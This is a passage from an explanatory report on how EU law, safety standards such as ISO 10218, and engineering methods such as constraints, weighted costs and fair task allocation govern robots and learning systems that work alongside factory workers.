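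The new rules apply to robots already in use only after a "substantial modification", a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates or increases a risk serious enough to need new protective measures. A software update can qualify. Whoever makes the change must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the requirements. A factory that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

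### Who checks a learning machine

For most machines, including ordinary robot arms, the manufacturer does this assessment itself. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions. Products in Part A always need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Part A includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. If the learned system is part of a larger machine, the notified body assesses only that system. It can examine a specimen of the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit individually.

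Part B covers other risky products, including devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. A product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

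Much therefore depends on the word "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define. Engineers often train a neural network to recognise people and then freeze it before sale. One could argue that such a network belongs in Part A because its behaviour evolved through machine learning, or that it does not because its behaviour no longer changes after sale. On the second reading, a company that builds a frozen network into its own truck might avoid outside assessment. Workers would still be at risk, because a frozen network can also fail to recognise someone kneeling behind a pallet.

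### Why machinery left the AI Act's high-risk regime

The AI Act lists the EU's product safety laws in an annex with two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, but they reach products covered by Section B only through each product's own law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B and obliged the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

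The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They must reflect its rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

Only machines that meet two conditions will be affected. The UK government explains these in a memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), written because the machinery rules also apply in Northern Ireland. The AI must serve as a safety component, and the product must belong to a category in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. Under the Omnibus's new definition, a safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Software used only for convenience,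 automation or better performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

Supporters of the change want to spare manufacturers duplicate work. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Its manufacturer might have had to assess it once under the AI Act and again as part of the complete machine. *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, from the testing company Intertek, also cites duplicated technical documentation. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the preamble to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, so many have few staff to handle a second set of rules. Two laws can also be interpreted differently, which makes it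 harder for a manufacturer to know what safe design requires.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) presented its objections in Social Europe in August 2026. It describes a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC fears that the AI Act's safeguards against such failures will be weaker in the Machinery Regulation, because nobody yet knows how the Commission will word them there. It also worries that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems like the forklift's brake. It argues that the change was unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication.

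The text of the Omnibus supports the unions on that last point. Its preamble lists provisions of the AI Act that let companies include AI checks in their existing procedures. The Omnibus also creates a new power to switch off duplicate requirements for products that remain in Section A, and lawmakers could have used the same power for machinery.

The ETUC's complaint about a two-year gap is weaker. The AI Act's requirements for products were originally due in August 2027 and had never applied to machinery. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 even for the products that stayed in Section A, so machinery would have waited until then anyway. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation will require the forklift's software to log its safety decisions if the system is self-evolving, although only authorities can demand the log. The regulation lacks specific rules on training data and bias.

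In the meantime, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. The ETUC replies that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace one that is missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

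The effect on workers' right to be informed gets little attention in this dispute. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Commission does not have to transfer that duty, and it would fit badly in a law about how manufacturers design machines. Employers who install a learned braking system will have to look to other laws on informing and consulting workers.

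### Software that assigns work or judges workers

The change for machinery does not affect software that manages people. The AI Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which includes employment. According to *Employment Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, this category covers decisions on the terms of work, promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks according to individual behaviour, traits or characteristics, and monitoring and evaluating workers. The category includes freelancers and platform workers as well as employees.

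A scheduler that gives heavy crates to whoever has lifted fastest in the past falls within the AI Act's high-risk category, but one that moves everyone to a different task after an hour probably would not, because it treats all workers alike. The MATE method that Studley and Winfield discuss would also fall within the category, because it adapts the work rate to each operator's ability and experience. This contrasts oddly with the Machinery Regulation, which requires designers to allow for differences in strength and stamina. The two laws are compatible, since the AI Act permits high-risk systems under conditions, but a company that adapts work to individuals for their own good will have more duties than one that sets the same pace for all.

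These duties can apply even when a foreman makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a tool as potentially high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, as DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act Draft Commission Guidelines Classification High Risk AI Systems* describes exemptions, including for systems that perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of work a person has already completed. Software that converts shift rosters from one format to another might be exempt, but a system that profiles people cannot be. EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of someone's performance at work.

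The supplier of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, meet criteria for the data used to train it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer has to assign competent people to that oversight and inform the workforce.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. If a supplier lawfully put a system on the market before that date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model, and the duties apply only once the design changes significantly. A factory could therefore buy performance-tracking software in 2028 that none of these duties cover.

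### Inferring emotions at work

The AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or heartbeat. It has applied since February 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

The Act's preamble distinguishes emotions, such as anger, shame or satisfaction, from physical states, such as pain and fatigue. A camera that detects a truck driver's eyes closing is detecting fatigue, so it falls outside the ban. Software that analyzes pickers' faces to detect whether the delivery robot annoys them is illegal, even if the company wants to use the results to improve the robot's behavior.

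Stress is harder to classify because the Commission's 2025 guidelines define the safety exception narrowly. It covers the protection of life and health but not the prevention of theft, and it doesn't permit general monitoring of stress levels at work. This affects one entry in Trentesaux and Caillaud's table, the production machine that learns to limit its operator's fatigue and stress. The machine is allowed to monitor fatigue, but if it estimates emotional stress from the operator's voice, its manufacturer would have to show that a specific danger to health or life justifies this.

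The Machinery Regulation still requires designers to reduce psychological stress, but they can do so without reading anyone's emotions. They can slow the machine, give people more room, or ask workers about their experience in trials, as the team at KLM's engine workshop did. Where the exception allows emotion recognition, the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk.

### What standards add

Laws don't define "minimum possible" in newtons or metres, so engineers have to work out the figures, many of which are in standards. Expert committees write these standards, and many of their members work for companies that make or install robots. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

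ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for robot manufacturers and another for the companies that build robots into a workplace. It incorporates most of an earlier specification for collaborative robots, including a formula for the distance between a moving robot and a person, and limits on contact force. It treats collaboration as a property of the application, not the robot, because an arm that is harmless carrying a sponge can be lethal carrying a knife. It also adds cybersecurity requirements.

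Its contact limits reflect an ethical judgement. They come from tests in which 100 adults reported when increasing pressure on 29 places on the body began to hurt. The drafters set the threshold at the start of pain, which is stricter than the start of injury, but they still accepted that robots will sometimes bump into people. Someone more sensitive than those volunteers may feel pain within the limits.

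BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, extends the methods of safety engineering to ethical harm, which it defines as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental wellbeing. Designers identify a robot's ethical hazards, such as loss of privacy, deception, overreliance or lost jobs, then assess each risk and look for ways to reduce it. The guide helps a team notice hazards it might have missed, but it cannot settle how much deskilling is too much. Deskilling is also harder to measure than the force a robot arm exerts on contact.

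IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by the engineers' association IEEE, describes a process for finding out which values matter and building them into a system. A team first studies how and where people will use the system. It then asks those affected what they care about, ranks the values, turns them into requirements, and records which design choice each requirement is linked to. Pickers might say they want to work without having to look over their shoulders. The team could then require that the robot never approach a working picker from behind, and test whether the robot meets that requirement. The standard prescribes no ranking of values, so two factories could both follow it properly and disagree about whether the pickers' peace of mind matters more than a faster delivery.

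Humanoid robots raise a more basic problem because the Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut the energy to its actuators once it has stopped. A two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person it stopped to protect. The regulation allows the power to stay on during a monitored stop if operation requires it, and it forbids emergency stops that create additional risks, but it doesn't specify how a humanoid can meet these conditions. In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Without a suitable harmonised standard, a manufacturer has to make its own case that a humanoid meets the legal requirements.

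### The United States and Japan

The United States has no comparable law on robot design. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots and relies instead on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The American robot safety standard, R15.06, adopts ISO 10218:2025 but is voluntary.

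That general duty is poorly suited to stress and repetitive strain. OSHA issued a rule on ergonomics in 2000, but Congress repealed it a few months later. The agency has since used the general duty against Amazon over ergonomic hazards, which led to a settlement in December 2024. Some states go further. Since 2022, California has required large warehouses to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. This law regulates the targets employers set, which the EU's Machinery Regulation does not cover.

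Japan's safety ordinance requires employers to put a fence or something equivalent around an industrial robot that could endanger workers, but excludes robots whose motors have a rated output of 80 watts or less. Since the end of 2013, the government has also allowed more powerful robots to work beside people if a risk assessment finds no remaining danger or the robot meets the ISO standards. Japan's 2025 AI law sets principles for developing and using AI but has no penalties for companies that ignore them.

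### Who decides where the law is silent

The delivery robot from the first section has to choose between a busy aisle and a longer route. If a separate certified scanner stops the robot before it can hit anyone, its route planner is probably not a safety component. If the planner doesn't assign or evaluate people's work, it isn't in the employment category either. So even in the EU, the law leaves largely open how often pickers should be interrupted so that parts arrive a minute sooner.

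An engineer usually makes the first decision, perhaps without noticing. The robot's cost map includes a default penalty for driving near a person, which becomes factory policy if nobody changes it. The engineer understands what the number does but may never have seen the aisles where the robot will drive. The employer then influences the result by setting delivery times and staffing levels. Employers are legally responsible for safety at work, which is a good reason to give them the decision, but they also profit when the robot saves time.

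Workers bear most of the risk and know where people really walk. An EU directive from 1989 requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect health and safety, but employers can still go ahead as planned afterwards.

German works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, have a stronger position. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever its purpose. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI has also been entitled to an outside expert paid for by the employer. A council could, for example, accept the log of where people walk only if the system deletes names and removes old entries after each shift.

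The council has less influence over a route planner that records nothing about people, although its rights on health protection may give it some say. Many smaller companies have no council. A council may also agree to more robot traffic in return for higher pay, and may give little thought to visiting lorry drivers, who can't vote for it.

The people who decide which ethical requirements apply may have little preparation for doing so. *Ethics in manufacturing* (Bozzelli, Lutters and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people at a February 2024 meeting in Paris of CIRP, an international academy for production engineering. Of the 45 who gave usable responses, only 25% had received training on ethics in manufacturing. When asked where ethics applies in manufacturing, 41% named labour practices and worker safety, 35% named environmental impact, and 35% named diversity, equity and inclusion.

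All the respondents came from one professional group and were surveyed at the first meeting of its working group on ethics. People who attend such a meeting are probably more interested in the subject than most production engineers, so training could be rarer elsewhere. The survey also can't show what shop-floor workers or factory managers know or want.

Bozzelli and colleagues propose a three-phase framework for working through an ethical dilemma. The people facing the dilemma first define the problem, including who is involved, the local culture and the values in conflict. They then compare possible decisions and their consequences, using their own views, ethical principles and existing laws or codes. Finally, they evaluate whether the outcome resolved the problem. For the aisle, they would weigh the pickers' concentration against the late parts, compare several routes and timetables, try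 one, and return to the question a few weeks later.

The framework gives no definitive answers, so that it can suit different cultures and industries. Bozzelli and colleagues acknowledge that its reliance on personal views can introduce bias and inconsistency, and that their work so far is not enough to test how well it works in practice. The experts they interviewed liked its clear structure but asked who in a company would carry out the steps.

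## How can an ethical requirement become a rule, a limit or a cost?

A factory may agree that pickers should not have to dodge robots, but before a route planner can apply this requirement, an engineer has to restate it in quantities the planner can estimate. Engineers commonly express such a requirement as a hard constraint, a strict priority order, a weighted cost or a limit on expected harm over time, and the robot's route can depend on which they choose.

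In this example, which uses invented figures, the delivery robot can take one of two routes. The short route through the pickers' aisle takes 40 seconds and has a 0.02 probability of a close approach, meaning that the robot comes nearer to a worker than the factory wants. The long route round the back takes 55 seconds and has a 0.002 probability of a close approach.

### A hard constraint

A hard constraint removes options before the planner compares the rest:

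*choose the route r with the lowest time(r), subject to risk(r) ≤ 0.005*

Here, *risk* means the probability of a close approach. The short route fails the test, so the robot takes the long one, even if the delivery is urgent. If a pallet blocks the long route, no permitted route remains and the robot must stop.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveys attempts to program ethics into machines and explains why constraints are appealing. Constraints specify what must not happen, and a system that satisfies them is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state. The system can also report which constraint stopped it. But some principles are very hard to turn into constraints, such as Nallur's example that the harm done must be in proportion to the goal. A factory would have the same trouble with "do not interrupt a picker without good reason".

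The certainty also holds only if the numbers are right. To show with 95% confidence that the long route's risk is below 0.005, the factory would need about 600 trips with no close approaches.

### A strict priority order

A priority order ranks the goals and uses a lower one only to break ties in a higher one, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match:

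*route A beats route B if risk(A) < risk(B), or if the risks are equal and time(A) < time(B)*

The robot again takes the long route. If a pallet blocks that route, the robot drives through the aisle, because under a priority order it always takes the best remaining option, even a bad one. That may be right if the robot is carrying a first-aid kit but wrong if it is carrying brackets.

If a planner ranks routes by risk and uses speed only to break ties, speed will hardly ever count, because estimated risks almost never tie exactly. A ten-minute detour with a risk of 0.0019 would rank above a 55-second route with a risk of 0.0020. An engineer can treat differences below 0.001 as ties, but comparing routes in pairs can then produce a cycle. Suppose route A takes 55 seconds with a risk of 0.0020, B takes 50 seconds with 0.0028, and C takes 45 seconds with 0.0036. B beats A on speed and C beats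 B on speed, but A beats C on risk. The planner avoids the cycle if it finds the lowest risk, keeps every route within 0.001 of it, and picks the fastest of those, which is B.

Some engineers imitate a ranking of rules by giving them penalties of very different sizes. Nallur describes an experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield gave a small humanoid robot Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics: do not harm people, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order. The robot predicted the results of its plans and penalized them most for harming people and least for failing to protect itself. Nallur calls the robot's ethics extremely fragile, because a typing error in the code could reverse its priorities. Penalties also add up, so if an injury carries a penalty of 1,000 points and a disobeyed order carries a penalty of one, the robot would injure someone to avoid disobeying 1,001 orders.

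### A weighted cost

A weighted cost puts harm and time on one scale:

*cost(r) = time(r) + w × risk(r)*

The weight *w* is the number of seconds the factory would give up to avoid one close approach. In seconds, the total is 40 + 0.02*w* for the short route and 55 + 0.002*w* for the long route. The totals are equal when 0.018*w* = 15, so *w* is about 833 seconds, or just under 14 minutes. The robot takes the short route through the aisle if the weight is lower than this and the long route if it is higher.

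Over 300 trips, the long route adds 75 minutes and cuts the expected number of close approaches from 6 to 0.6. A safety representative can argue about the choice when it is stated in these terms, but few people would notice a penalty of 500 in a configuration file.

The planner also changes routes when conditions change, which can be good or bad for the pickers. With a weight of 1,000, the long route costs 57 and the short one 60, so the robot takes the long route. If roadworks in the yard stretch that route to 70 seconds, its cost rises to 72 and the robot switches to the short route through the aisle. The pickers then face ten times the risk they did the day before, although nobody has decided to accept that increase. The formula also adds the company's lost time to the pickers' frights, even though these losses fall on different people.

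### A limit on expected harm over time

A limit on the risk of each trip does not limit the total over many trips. At a risk of 0.002 per trip, a robot that makes 10,000 trips will average 20 close approaches without breaking the limit of 0.005. A *constrained Markov decision process* limits the total instead.

The crowd-aware planner described earlier is based on an ordinary Markov decision process. Solving this kind of model gives a *policy*, which assigns an action to every state the robot can be in, such as "at the store, aisle busy, battery half full", to minimize the expected total cost. The policy takes later steps into account. For example, a detour may use up battery and force the robot to recharge just before the shift changes.

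The constrained version keeps a second tally, for harm, and gives it a budget *d*:

*minimise E[t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ], subject to E[h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ] ≤ d*

*E* means the expected value, *t* is the time each step takes, and *h* is the harm expected from it. If the budget is three close approaches in 300 trips, a robot that has no information about the state of the aisle can take the short route 133 times. Suppose a camera shows that the aisle is quiet on half the trips and busy on the other half, and the short route's risk is 0.006 when quiet and 0.034 when busy. The average risk is still 0.02, but the robot can take the short route on all 150 quiet trips and 56 of the busy ones.

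| Policy over 300 trips | Extra time compared with always using the aisle | Expected close approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Always the short route | none | 6.0 |
| Always the long route | 75 minutes | 0.6 |
| Budget of 3, state of the aisle unknown | 42 minutes | 3.0 |
| Budget of 3, state of the aisle known | 24 minutes | 3.0 |

One way to solve such a problem is to add a time penalty for each close approach, find the policy with the lowest total of time and penalties, and raise the penalty until the policy fits the budget. In the last row, the final penalty is about 469 seconds per close approach. A factory that sets a budget therefore also sets a penalty implicitly.

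The budget limits only the average. If close approaches happen independently, a robot that expects three will have six or more in about one period out of twelve. Nor does the budget protect any particular person. The 56 busy trips could all fall at the same hour and bother the same two pickers, unless the engineer adds a separate budget for each part of the aisle or each shift. (Engineers can also impose such a budget while a robot is learning, which raises problems of its own.)

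### How close may a moving arm come?

ISO 10218 contains a hard constraint for robot arms that share a space with people. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the arm slows down early enough to stop before that person can reach it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the formulas for the required distance, which date from a 2016 specification, are now in the standard's Annex L. The annex is normative, so anyone who uses this method and claims to follow the standard has to apply it.

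*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the 2016 specification's formula:

*protective distance = distance the person covers until the robot has stopped + distance the robot covers before it starts to brake + its braking distance + allowance for a body part the sensor has not yet detected + sensor error + error in the robot's position*

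In this example, an arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second. The other values come from an experiment in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026): a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, and 0.25 metres for the last three terms together. The arm therefore needs 0.4 seconds to brake.

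| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the arm | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) | 0.88 |
| Arm moves before braking | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arm brakes | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 |
| Allowances | fixed | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1.48 |

The person's walking accounts for more than half the total. The formula can also be solved for speed, which gives a speed limit for each distance. At 0.94 metres the arm may move at most half a metre per second, and at 0.49 metres it must stand still.

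The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), which covers where to place protective devices. The standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, so the calculation leaves out someone who trips and falls towards the arm. It applies to people aged 14 and over.

The distance rule has gaps for mobile machines. The second part of ISO 10218, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), does not cover hazards from the movement of a robot's mobile platform, so its rule does not govern the delivery robot's driving. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 added a distance calculation for mobile machinery. The distance is harder still to calculate for walking robots. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, so engineers can only work from the worst time they have measured.

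Experiments with robot arms show the difference between a limit and a cost. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control*, simulated springs pulled an arm towards its post and pushed it away from a person's hand, so the two goals competed much as they do in a weighted cost. The required distance was 0.35 metres. With the weakest springs, the arm was too close for an average of 4.6 seconds in trials lasting over a minute. With stronger, longer-range springs, it was still too close for an average of 0.5 seconds. The calculation of the required distance assumed that people move towards the robot at no more than 0.8 metres per second. At 1.6 metres per second, the required distance would have been 0.53 metres.

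Parma and colleagues instead made the distance a constraint that every command must satisfy. Their main controller uses weighted costs only for lesser goals, such as staying on the planned path and keeping up speed. If no command satisfies the constraints, the arm brakes as hard as it can.

They also found that how much a safety limit slows a robot's work depends heavily on how well the robot predicts people's movements. In simulations of 15,000 seconds, a robot with a conventional safety filter, which assumes that a person keeps approaching at constant speed, completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. With a controller that also used the person's acceleration, it completed 994 laps with the same 0.25-metre minimum distance. However, this controller made the robot stray from its path to get round people, which could make it hit other equipment or confuse the operator. The main controller,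 which limits such detours, reduced the average deviation by 63%.

A factory can also combine a limit with a cost when it sets up a robot cell. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, filmed where people walked around two working cells over several shifts. For each protective field that satisfied the distance formula, their software added up the time lost to two causes:

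*lost time = (cost of one stop × rate of stops) + (cost of slow running × fraction of speed lost)*

A large safety field around a robot arm lets the arm move fast, but passers-by keep triggering stops. Shrinking the field reduces the stops but requires a slower arm or harder braking. In one cell, the software proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Output rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, but the sample is small, and confidentiality agreements prevent the researchers from publishing all their data.

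A safety engineer reviews each proposal before anyone changes the cell, so a camera error cannot directly endanger workers. But both terms in the formula measure lost production time, so the software does not count any dislike operators have of the boundary being 30 centimetres closer.

### Who gets the heavy jobs?

When software assigns tasks, an ethical requirement has to cover how a harm is distributed as well as how large it is. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) describes a scheduler that can minimise either a whole team's fatigue or one individual's, and notes that this raises the question of which allocation is fair.

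The two aims can conflict. In another invented example, Ana, Ben and Chris have to share six lifting jobs. Each job adds 3 points of strain for Ana, 4 for Ben and 5 for Chris. Anyone who isn't lifting does light work that adds none.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chris | Total strain | Highest strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | 6 jobs, 18 points | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Lowest total, with a cap of 12 per person | 4 jobs, 12 points | 2 jobs, 8 points | 0 | 20 | 12 |
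| Lowest strain for the worst-off person | 3 jobs, 9 points | 2 jobs, 8 points | 1 job, 5 points | 22 | 9 |
| Most equal strain | 2 jobs, 6 points | 2 jobs, 8 points | 2 jobs, 10 points | 24 | 10 |

Minimising total strain assigns Ana every job because she is the strongest, which could injure her over the months. A cap of 12 prevents the worst of this but adds two points to the total. It does nothing to reduce her strain below 12, and Chris still lifts nothing. Minimising the highest individual strain brings Ana down to 9 but raises the total again.

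The most equal plan has the highest total load and puts the most strain on Chris, who copes least well with lifting, even though it looks fair. It has the smallest average gap between each person's load and the mean, the measure used in *Multi-Worker Assembly Line Rebalancing with Relevance-Guided Configuration Preservation* (2026). Compared with the plan that protects the worst-off person, it gives Ana 3 points less and Chris 5 points more.

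A cap, like a speed limit or a route constraint, can leave the scheduler without a permitted option. With a cap of 8 points, the three workers can do only five of the six jobs, so the sixth has to wait or go to a machine. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes schedulers that work this way. One gives the robot priority for a task when the worker's score on REBA, a standard posture assessment, exceeds a safe threshold. Another hands tasks to the robot when fatigue passes a limit and returns them once the person has recovered. *Production scheduling for human–robot collaborative assembly workstations* (Park, Lim and Lee, 2025) also treats fatigue as a constraint.

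These methods need a strain figure for each person, which many schedulers lack. The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) criticises current methods for attaching ergonomic scores to the workstation instead of the worker. Designers score each operation in advance, so the scheduler ignores differences between bodies and how strain builds up during a shift. If the software gave every lifting job 4 points, giving each worker two jobs would look equal, and Chris's 10 points would appear as 8. Measuring each person fixes this, but it requires closer monitoring and can bring the scheduler into the AI Act's high-risk category.

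Changing an unfair plan also disrupts people's work. *A Multi-Worker Assembly Line Rebalancing with Spatial and Ergonomic Considerations* (2025) tested this on assembly lines with 10 to 40 tasks. When the existing plan was poor, making it fairer meant moving more tasks, though large improvements were possible without excessive changes.

*A Multi-Strategy Crested Porcupine Optimizer for Work–Family Resource Allocation* quantifies the trade-off between a low average burden and an even spread by comparing the best shift rosters that two optimisation methods found for the same test problem. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone carries the same burden and approaches 1 when one person carries it all.

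| Measure | Roster with the lower average burden | Roster with the better overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Average work–family conflict | 1.082 | 1.149 |
| Gini coefficient of that burden | 0.255 | 0.096 |
| Breaches of contract and consecutive-day rules, per worker | 0.167 | 0 |
| Rests shorter than 11 hours | 9 | 13 |

The fairer roster had an average burden about 6% higher, but it spread the burden much more evenly and complied fully with the contract rules. It also had more short rests, which a measure of work–family conflict may not fully capture. A hard constraint of 11 hours' rest would have ruled out both rosters. The optimiser evened out the burden partly by moving night shifts to the employees with the fewest care duties, who may well have other reasons to dislike working at night.

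### Conditions to meet or a score to improve

Managers face a similar choice for the factory as a whole. Berrah and Trentesaux (2021), in *Decision-Making in Future Industrial Systems*, describe two views of ethics. The conventional view treats ethics as fixed, non-negotiable conditions and rules that a system must meet throughout its life. The alternative treats it as a factor of performance, with a key performance indicator (KPI) that managers can measure, more or less directly, and improve over time, as they do with scrap rates or late deliveries. Berrah and Trentesaux call the two views complementary, but the views can lead to opposite decisions about the same event.

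Suppose a monitoring system shows one operator's error rate to the whole team. If preventing such disclosures is a fixed condition, the system has failed and someone has to correct it before it runs again. If the number of disclosures is only an indicator, a fall from ten last year to one this year counts as good progress, even though it doesn't help the operator whose errors were shown.

Fixed conditions have weaknesses too. A factory that meets a strain cap of 12 gets no credit for reducing the highest strain to 9. Conditions can also go out of date, as the limits in ISO 10218 would if committees never revised them. Few conditions on a robot can be absolute. A rule such as "never come too close to a picker" depends on sensors that sometimes fail, so in practice the engineer has to attach a probability to it.

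An indicator can track gradual improvement, but it gives managers a reason to improve the figure however they can. If the factory counts complaints about robots, a supervisor can lower the count by discouraging people from complaining. An average across the factory can also fall while one aisle gets worse. And when ethics is one indicator among many, high output can offset poor results on ethics unless the company rules that out.

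Berrah, Clivillé and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial Performance*, tried to bring ethics into performance management at a manufacturer. They describe performance by its objectives, results and means, and ask whether each of these and each link between them is ethical. For example, they consider a link unethical when a manager sets an unattainable objective to make someone fail.

The manufacturer wanted to trace all of its products and processes, and to give every workstation a control panel so that operators could work more autonomously. Ethical questions about these goals led the company to extend the deadline for traceability, consult people about possible uses of their data, and provide training and coaching for operators who might struggle with their new autonomy. The case study measures traceability by the share of products tracked and autonomy by the number of dashboards installed,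 but it addresses ethics through questions and actions, without a score. It therefore supports including ethics in management reviews more than adopting an ethics KPI.

UPHF's *Projet ETHICS 4.0* describes a larger attempt, a French project with the bearing manufacturer NTN-SNR that runs from 2024 to 2027. The project aims to produce a tool that identifies ethical risks and includes them in the management of industrial performance.

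Some values may lose their meaning when expressed as a number. Guillen and Teodoro (2022), who are legal researchers, hold that AI on the shop floor must ensure human dignity. Operators should not be treated as objects, and the loss of skills or meaningful work can also undermine their dignity. Immanuel Kant held that people have dignity rather than a price, because no equivalent can replace them. On this view, a dignity score of 92% makes no sense, because it suggests that humiliating one worker is acceptable if enough others feel respected, or that a bonus could make up for it. Measuring respect may also reduce it, if workers have to wear sensors or fill in a weekly survey about their feelings.

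Defenders of measurement can reply that counting violations of an ethical requirement does not make them an acceptable trade-off. A hospital counts operations on the wrong patient to find out whether its rule against them works, and its target stays at zero. A factory could likewise count how often its software showed someone's performance to colleagues, or how often an operator could not get a decision explained. Without such counts, a promise to respect workers is hard to check, and managers can keep making it however workers are treated.

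The reply works for definite acts, such as a disclosure. It is weaker for deskilling or the feeling of being treated as part of the machine, because a count covers only the signs that someone thought to define. The reply also depends on keeping the count out of any formula that adds it to output. Otherwise the count becomes a price, and an optimiser can trade a disclosure for a certain number of seconds.

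The two views therefore suit different entries in Trentesaux and Caillaud's table. "Never disclose operators' performance" works best as a condition, with a count to detect breaches, because a benefit to the company does not undo the harm to the operator. Limiting fatigue suits an indicator, since less strain is usually better and there is no natural threshold, but it also needs a cap per person because one worker can be exhausted even when the average is good. For the delivery robot, the factory could keep the limit of 0.005 on every trip, publish the number of close approaches each month, and lower the limit when these figures show that the robot can do better.

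## What should a system do when its rules conflict or run out?

A limit on close approaches suits ordinary deliveries, but a factory's rules can contradict each other or fail to cover an event. For example, a fire alarm might sound while the delivery robot is driving through an emergency exit. If one rule makes every vehicle stop when the alarm sounds and another forbids vehicles to stand in an exit, the robot cannot obey both. If two fires start at once in a plant whose engineers planned for only one, there may be no suitable rule.

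Some engineers want to handle such cases with an *ethical controller*, a component that checks or selects a system's actions by ethical rules, predicted results or both. Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2021) describe one for factories and trains in *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems*. They combine rules with predictions because each makes up for a weakness of the other. After an accident, rules make it clear what the system should have done, but nobody can list every situation in advance or guarantee that exactly one rule will fit each. Predicting results works even in situations nobody foresaw, but it can produce decisions that society rejects or that experts can't explain. Someone also has to choose whether to count consequences over seconds, days or years.

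### How the ethical controller works

The controller first classifies the situation using both the event and the state of the system at the time, because the same event can mean different things in different states. For example, Trentesaux and Karnouskos suggest that a plant alert a security guard if two workers shout, run or fight. Two people running may normally mean trouble, but during a fire alarm they should be running.

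| Classification | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Known situation, nothing ethical at stake | Leaves normal control in charge, with a safety filter that, for example, caps the speed |
| Known situation, ethical risk, rules point to one action | Applies the deontological rules |
| Known situation, ethical risk, rules leave several actions or none | Simulates the options, picks the one with the best predicted results and logs the decision |
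| Unknown situation | Simulates a set of default behaviours, picks the best and logs the decision |

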